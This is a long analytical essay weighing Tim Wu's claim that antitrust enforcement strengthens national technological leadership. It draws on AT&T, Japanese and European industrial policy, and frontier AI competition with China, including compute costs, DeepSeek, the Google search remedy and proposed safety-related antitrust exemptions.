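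The link between the breakup and Lucent's collapse is much less clear. Lucent was still the world's largest telecom equipment company in 1999, fifteen years after the breakup. Nortel, which had gained American customers because of the breakup, collapsed as well. Atkinson also blames several later events. After Congress opened local telephone service to competition in 1996, more than two thousand new carriers raised money and ordered equipment. Lucent lent its customers $1.5 billion to buy its equipment, and many of the carriers then failed. Lucent and Nortel also cut research to meet their profit targets. Thomas Lauria, a former Lucent official, told Marketplace (2019) that deregulation had caused the boom and ultimately the bust.

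China's government also played a part. ITIF's *How China's Mercantilist Policies Have Undermined Global Innovation in the Telecom Equipment* (2020) argues that without unfair state support Huawei and ZTE, China's other large equipment maker, would have had almost no market share, even at home. Atkinson adds that Beijing made foreign manufacturers share their technology in return for access to Chinese customers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that governments need to support strategic industries. That is an argument for subsidies, which don't require leaving a monopoly intact.

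The way AT&T was divided may also have mattered. Atkinson thinks Western Electric would probably have survived if AT&T had kept the local telephone companies, which were its natural customers, and spun off long distance. AT&T's management kept long distance instead because it wanted to enter the computer business. The breakup probably weakened the American equipment industry but did not destroy it. AT&T is still the hardest case for Wu, because officials warned that the country could lose its leadership and it eventually did.

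### Did Japan really have national champions?

Japan's trade ministry, MITI, tried to plan the electronics industry. In the early 1970s it organized six computer makers into three pairs to develop machines that could compete with IBM's, and later in the decade it paid for joint research on chips. NTT, which had a monopoly on domestic telephone service until 1985, bought most of its equipment from a small group of favoured suppliers, including NEC and Fujitsu. Atkinson quotes NTT's president as saying in 1981 that the company would buy only "mops and buckets" from the United States.

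But NTT was unusual in having no competitors. Japan's most successful exporters mostly had many domestic rivals. NEC, Fujitsu and Hitachi all made computers, Sony competed with Matsushita and Sharp, and Toyota competed with Nissan, Honda and several smaller car makers. MITI wanted fewer car companies and tried to discourage Honda from making cars.

*Competing At Home To Win Abroad* (Sakakibara and Porter, 2001) counts against Wu's description of Japan but supports his economics. Sakakibara and Porter studied a wide range of Japanese industries, measuring rivalry by how much companies' market shares shifted, because a market with few companies can still be fiercely competitive. Industries with more domestic rivalry had larger shares of world exports, especially where research mattered most, and trade protection was associated with weaker exports. They conclude that local competition, rather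 than monopoly or a sheltered home market, makes an industry competitive abroad. The study doesn't establish that rivalry caused the stronger exports, since rapid export growth might itself shift market shares at home.

In a 1996 study of 13 sectors between 1955 and 1990, Richard Beason and David Weinstein found that Japanese government help went disproportionately to slow-growing industries, with no evidence that it raised productivity. Electrical machinery, which includes electronics, grew fastest but received relatively little help. This makes it hard to credit MITI with Japan's rise in electronics, and it also weakens Wu's case for blaming protection for the later decline.

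American antitrust may even have helped some of these Japanese companies, as ITIF argues about RCA's patents. Langlois explains that RCA's 1958 settlement made the patents free only to American companies, so RCA licensed aggressively abroad, where it could still earn royalties. By 1960 about 80 percent of its royalties came from Japan.

Wu's account fits Japan's personal computer market better. NEC held more than half of it through most of the 1980s with its own design, and Japan never developed a packaged software industry comparable to America's. But NEC owed much of its position to the difficulty of displaying Japanese characters on foreign machines, and Japanese businesses preferred custom software. Japan also had less venture capital than the United States, and its economy stagnated after share and property prices crashed in the early 1990s.

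Wu's comparison also depends heavily on which industries and years he looks at. By the mid-1980s, Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips, and Intel had left that business. Someone comparing the two countries then might have concluded that Japan's approach was working.

Wu uses the car industry as his example of what happens without a breakup. The Justice Department drafted a 104-page complaint against General Motors in the 1960s but never filed it, and Japanese companies then took much of the American market. Wu blames GM's failure in small cars partly on managers who had taken control away from its separate divisions. Langlois points out that GM combined many of its factories in 1965 partly to make the company harder to break up. The threat of antitrust action may therefore have made IBM more open but GM more centralized, which suggests that the threat alone doesn't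 reliably produce the results Wu wants.

### European champions

European governments supported their own computer companies against IBM, with poor results. Britain encouraged a series of mergers that created ICL in 1968, and Japan's Fujitsu bought control of it in 1990. France nationalized Bull in 1982 and spent years covering its losses. Wu says the British and Japanese strategies produced, at best, plausible rivals to IBM and left little room for a software industry.

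Airbus is the main counterexample. France and Germany set it up in 1970, other governments joined, and public loans helped pay for its aircraft. It has no European rival in large passenger jets, yet it overtook Boeing in deliveries for the first time in 2003. Wu discusses only the American side. In 1997 US regulators let Boeing buy McDonnell Douglas, its last domestic competitor in passenger jets, and he thinks Boeing has suffered from the lack of competition since.

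Airbus had government money but not a protected market. European airlines could buy from Boeing, and often did, whereas Bull could rely on orders from the French state. A national champion can apparently succeed if it has to compete for its customers, even when all its competitors are foreign. Wu considers foreign competition a poor substitute for competition at home, but airliners cost so much to develop that there may not be room for two European manufacturers.

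### How else Washington responded to Japan

Wu's comparison leaves out much of what the American government did. In 1984, the year AT&T's breakup took effect, Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, which relaxed antitrust law for companies that did research together. Courts had to weigh the benefits of a joint project before ruling it illegal, and companies that registered their project no longer risked paying triple damages. In 1987, 14 American chipmakers formed a research consortium called Sematech, and the Defense Department paid about half of its costs.

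Washington also pressured Japan over trade. In 1981 it persuaded Japan to limit car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year. A 1986 agreement required Japan to stop selling chips below cost and to open its market to foreign producers. When President Reagan decided Japan wasn't complying, he imposed 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods.

Joint research of this kind was partly an imitation of Japan. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara found that Japanese consortia worked best on basic research, and perhaps less well when their members were direct competitors. Joint research is compatible with Wu's view, since companies can share early research and still compete to sell products. But the United States did respond to Japan partly by relaxing antitrust. Enforcement against large companies also became much weaker after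 1982, well before the American technology boom of the 1990s.

### Which causal claims survive

The strongest finding in Wu's favour is that the AT&T breakup led to more American invention and did not ruin Bell's best research. He also has good evidence that the threat of a lawsuit made IBM sell software separately sooner than it otherwise would have. The claim that fear of antitrust kept IBM from controlling the personal computer is only plausible.

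The claim that antitrust explains why the United States beat Japan has much less support. Wu compares four American industries between 1960 and 2007 and finds that computing and telecommunications, where enforcement was aggressive, grew far faster than cars and aerospace, where it was not. But computers would probably have improved faster than aircraft under almost any policy. Wu acknowledges this problem and claims only that antitrust contributed.

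The companies' warning about Japan also doesn't hold as a general rule. The United States sued IBM, its leading computer company, and still kept its lead in computing. It did eventually lose its lead in telephone equipment, and the breakup of AT&T was probably one of the reasons.

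## Whether frontier AI changes the argument

Wu still holds the view he set out against Facebook in 2018. His book *The Age of Extraction*, published in November 2025, describes how technology platforms went from helping other businesses to taking money from them. Discussing it on a WSJ podcast, *Biden's Antitrust Architect on How Big Tech Threatens U.S. Prosperity* (2025), he said he feared that Silicon Valley could become "inefficient, bloated, and bested by foreign competitors" if the country did not rein in monopoly power.

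Wu's main article about AI, *Could America win the AI race but lose the war?* (Financial Times, December 2025), makes a mostly different argument. In the version that a New York neighbourhood paper soon reprinted as *Can AI Success Cost the U.S. Its Edge?*, he warns that the United States is staking too much on one technology. Its large technology companies had spent more than $350 billion on AI infrastructure in a year, against perhaps $100 billion in China. But China had put about $940 billion into clean energy in 2024, and it made 70 percent of the world's electric vehicles and more than 75 percent of its batteries. Wu thinks that if AI disappoints, the United States could win the AI race but lose the larger economic contest.

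This is an argument for diversification, and it doesn't depend much on antitrust. A country with twenty competing AI companies could also overinvest in AI. Wu connects the two by arguing that groupthink is more likely when a few companies make most of the spending decisions. But he also says that venture capitalists and stock market investors share the enthusiasm, so many independent investors have made the same bet.

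Wu returns to his older argument when he calls the AI race "an excellent messaging and lobbying tool" and names Schmidt and Zuckerberg among those who have used it against antitrust. He does so again when he suggests that the large technology companies may be spending so much on AI to keep startups from replacing them.

Wu thought AI progress might soon level off, as the speed of air travel did, though he said nobody could know. Progress sped up instead. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, gives scores on an index that Anthropic compiles from many tests. The score of the company's best released model rose from 169.9 in June 2026 to 179.4 in the autumn, and an unreleased model reached 186.3 in November. This weakens Wu's doubts about the technology, but it doesn't settle whether the spending will pay off or whether a country can safely neglect batteries.

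In *Is Antitrust Enough?*, a review of Wu's book, Eby (2026) argues that Wu underestimates how much Washington has come to depend on the technology companies. A government that relies on a company for AI may hesitate to sue it. But Eby also notes that the Trump administration had so far continued every major case against these companies.

### Does AI reward size too strongly?

Frontier AI is extremely expensive. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Thompson's warning that a mid-sized company could not assemble the necessary computing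 power looks more plausible now than it did in 2019.

Yet new companies did enter, with OpenAI starting in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Together with Google, they now make the strongest public models, ahead of Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which began with far more money, data and engineers than either newcomer. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI was the first to build a hugely popular chatbot with it. Google may have hesitated partly because a chatbot that answers questions directly could hurt its search advertising, which would fit Arrow's replacement effect.

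But these entrants needed the giants' help. Microsoft put about $13 billion into OpenAI, Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic, and Google also invested in Anthropic. Much of that money went back to the investors as payment for cloud computing. FTC staff reported in January 2025 that such deals could give the cloud companies a share of revenue and access to confidential information. A giant can therefore profit from a possible rival, and gain some influence over it, without buying it outright.

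Defenders of large companies can fairly say that the giants' profits paid for the new competition, but several giants competed to finance it. Anthropic could take money and computing power from both Amazon and Google, and would have been in a much weaker bargaining position with a single cloud monopoly.

Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion when it filed to go public in October 2026 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). It had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that it must keep paying these bills even though its customers can leave at any time. If demand fell, new AI companies might have to sell themselves to established technology companies, an outcome that Wheeler (2026) warns of in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* and compares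 to the aftermath of the railroad busts. Merger control would then matter more than any breakup.

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. He wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability. The figure includes later training as well as the initial stage, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded that number of operations.

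A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million, or 1.4 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter. This estimate assumes a price of $2 per chip-hour and a chip such as Nvidia's H100, which performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that speed, the run would take about 70 million chip-hours.

Many companies can afford a single training run, but learning how to do it well is harder. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. A company that already knows a good method can train a strong model fairly cheaply, but discovering the method may cost billions. It is therefore easier to follow the leaders than to overtake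 them. How easy depends on how quickly ideas spread through published papers, open-weight models and employees who change jobs.

Wu's history of computing is an imperfect guide to frontier AI. Small computers displaced mainframes partly because their makers didn't need to rent an IBM mainframe to build them. AI startups, by contrast, have trained their models in data centres owned by the companies they may displace. The comparison works better for using AI than for developing it, since many businesses can run a small open-weight model on their own machines.

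AI models also differ from social networks in a way that should reassure Wu. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, which makes it hard to leave. Large models lack such network effects, according to Caixin Global's commentary *America risks an AI bubble while China risks falling behind* (2026). If customers can switch easily, a lead in models may not become a monopoly. Monopoly is probably a greater danger in cloud computing, chips and the apps and phones through which people reach AI. Many remedies in those markets would leave the data centres intact. For example, regulators could ban exclusive contracts without making any company smaller.

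Automated AI research could weaken Wu's argument. As Mowshowitz reads its filing, Anthropic told investors that it plans to use AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. If this can make a small lead compound, the old antitrust cases are weak evidence, because IBM's computers could not design their own successors. But this is a reason to protect whichever company is ahead at the time, which may not be an established one, since two of today's leaders were new entrants.

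### Does China protect national champions?

Thompson told Wu in 2019 that China wasn't going after Alibaba. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted a record share sale by Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for stopping merchants from selling on rival sites. They made Tencent, the owner of WeChat, give up exclusive music rights, and they blocked its plan to merge China's two largest game-streaming sites. In 2022 the ride-hailing company Didi paid about $1.2 billion for breaking data laws.

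Some of these actions resemble the cases Wu wants, but others had more to do with political control. The Ant sale collapsed days after Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticized financial regulators in public. The crackdown also frightened investors, and Beijing relaxed it as the economy slowed. The crackdown shows that China does not always shield its giants, but it is poor evidence that antitrust helped Chinese AI.

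Beijing did pick champions in AI. In 2017 it named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek to a "national team" and gave each a field to develop. DeepSeek, which later became China's best-known AI developer, was not among them and grew out of an investment firm. In May 2024 it released a very cheap model, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu cut their own prices sharply within weeks. Startups such as Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax compete with all of them.

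The Chinese government still helps a great deal. It runs investment funds, and local authorities subsidize computing power. It also restricts foreign chatbots, so Chinese developers rarely face OpenAI or Anthropic at home. In chips, its support for Huawei and the manufacturer SMIC looks much more like backing national champions. Chinese AI models therefore come from a sheltered but fiercely competitive market. Such a market is closer to Japan's successful export industries than to a protected monopoly, and it supports Wu's economics better than it supports any claim that China is bound to fail.

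The best Chinese models, many of them open-weight, trail the best public American ones by some months. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* explains that China has focused on spreading cheap, near-frontier models, largely because US export controls limit its supply of chips. The true gap is probably larger, since Anthropic's best unreleased model is well ahead of anything the company sells.

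This lead is hard to attribute to American competition policy. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan said that the United States would have a decisive advantage if only computing power and the race to human-level AI mattered. American companies can buy far more advanced chips, and that alone might keep them ahead even under quite different antitrust policies.

### DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan

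DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, and within a week Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in one day. Al Majalla's *Chinese AI is catching up, posing a dilemma for Donald Trump* reports that DeepSeek apparently trained the underlying model on about 2,000 second-rate chips, while Meta used 16,000 first-class chips for a model that DeepSeek beat on some rankings.

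Lina Khan, who had just left the FTC, responded in *The New York Times* in February. She compared DeepSeek to a canary in a coal mine, a warning that American technology becomes vulnerable to Chinese rivals when it lacks competition at home. She thought the government should stop treating the largest technology companies as national champions and enforce the law against them.

DeepSeek supports part of Wu's argument, because it was a small outsider that found efficiencies richer companies had missed or had little reason to look for. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were already competing hard in the United States, so the American industry was not a sheltered monopoly. A shortage of chips may also have pushed DeepSeek towards efficiency more than competition did. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was access to advanced chips, not money, which suggests that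 computing power still mattered a great deal to DeepSeek despite its efficiency.

The Trump administration took a different approach that July in its AI Action Plan. It told the FTC to review investigations begun under President Biden to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation", and to review older orders and settlements and change or cancel any that did. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, describes the plan's premise as a contest that one country will win, gaining overwhelming economic and military advantages.

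This resembles the China argument, but the FTC also enforces consumer protection law. In December 2025, for example, it cancelled an order unrelated to monopoly against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. The plan also encouraged open-weight models and better access to computing for startups and academics, which Wu would presumably welcome.

Many people who call for beating China do not ask for weaker antitrust. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for export controls to slow China's AI development. Defence companies such as Palantir used the rivalry with China to seek a bigger Pentagon budget for AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. These companies may gain from what they propose, but one can support export controls or military spending and still want to break up Google.

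### Google's appeal to national security

Google made the China argument itself after Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that it had illegally monopolized online search. The Justice Department wanted the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser and share data with rivals. As the remedy hearings began in April 2025, Google warned these measures would hold back American innovation during a race with China.

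The department had already dropped its request that the court make Google sell its investments in AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic had objected, and the department decided that a forced sale could have unintended consequences. The antitrust remedy might have hurt one of the new companies that antitrust is supposed to help.

In September 2025 Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome. He banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, browser and Gemini AI app, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. He let Google keep paying other companies to feature its products. AI strongly influenced the decision, mainly because Mehta thought companies such as OpenAI had become stronger competitors to Google than any search engine had been for decades. Most of the competitors he had in mind were American.

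Under the order, a competitor can receive the data only if it poses no risk to US national security. This condition is a useful answer to ITIF's complaint about RCA, whose licences helped Japanese manufacturers. A court worried about technology leaking abroad can limit who receives it and still make the monopolist share it with others.

The order could also help an AI company directly. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT at OpenAI, testified that OpenAI asked Google for access to its search data in 2024 and that Google refused. If such data improves chatbots, sparing Google the order would have protected one American AI developer from competition with another.

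### Chinese rivals in AI antitrust cases

A newer objection is that regulators define the AI industry too narrowly. Truth on the Market's *The Missing Rival* argues that they worry about Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic while barely considering Chinese developers, one of the fastest-growing sources of competition. It criticizes early intervention in the European Union, Brazil and Italy, where regulators acted on plausible theories of harm without first proving that harm had occurred.

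The objection is right about market analysis. If American businesses can easily switch to a Chinese open-weight model, that limits how much American developers can charge, and regulators should take that into account. American courts already consider foreign rivals, as the judge did with TikTok in the Meta case. An American company that faces enough competition from Chinese models can therefore win an antitrust case under ordinary law, without special protection. The existence of those models doesn't justify letting a company that still holds a monopoly exclude other rivals.

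The answer may differ by market. A Chinese model that anyone can download might hold down the price of American models but not the price of cloud computing, since customers may have to run it on an American company's cloud. Government agencies and other security-conscious customers may be unable to use the model at all.

In December 2025, for example, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend new rules to keep rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp. The rivals affected included OpenAI and Microsoft. An exemption for Meta would have protected it from other American companies, with no obvious benefit to the United States in its contest with China.

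### Security reviews and a request to slow down

Bologa (2026) reported in *AI Antitrust* that by December 2026, regulators in the United States and Europe were investigating possible monopolies in several parts of the AI industry. Two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had just proposed ways to consider national security in such cases. Matt Pearl (2026), in *National Security Cannot Be an Afterthought in Antitrust Enforcement*, wants security experts to assess how a remedy would affect the American lead over China before the government commits to enforcement. Surnow (2026), in *National Security and Competition Policy*, recommends two tests for judging an antitrust action's security implications and whether they justify looking beyond consumer welfare.

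An early review could catch problems, such as a licensing order that would pass sensitive technology to a foreign competitor. But the Defense Department was a major customer of AT&T when it opposed the company's breakup, and the government now buys AI from several of the companies it might sue. A fair review would also have to consider the security risks of leaving a monopoly alone, including the dependence on a few suppliers that worries Sitaraman.

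AI companies have asked for antitrust relief for almost the opposite reason to Facebook's. They want an exemption that would let them agree to slow down AI development, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Antitrust law generally bars competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that each company could separately adopt common limits on its models until it could understand and monitor those models well enough. Separate commitments carry less legal risk than an agreement, but each company would have to trust its rivals to keep theirs.

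Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted that the companies were sincere in asking for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, as Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His suspicion is reasonable, since established companies often benefit from rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow, but the effect would depend largely on how the rules were designed. A limit on only the most capable models would hold back the leaders and give others time to catch up, including Chinese developers if they didn't join. A costly licensing system for everyone would do more to protect incumbents. Congress could write a narrow antitrust exemption that covers agreements on safety limits but not on prices or customers, much as it relaxed the rules for joint research in 1984.
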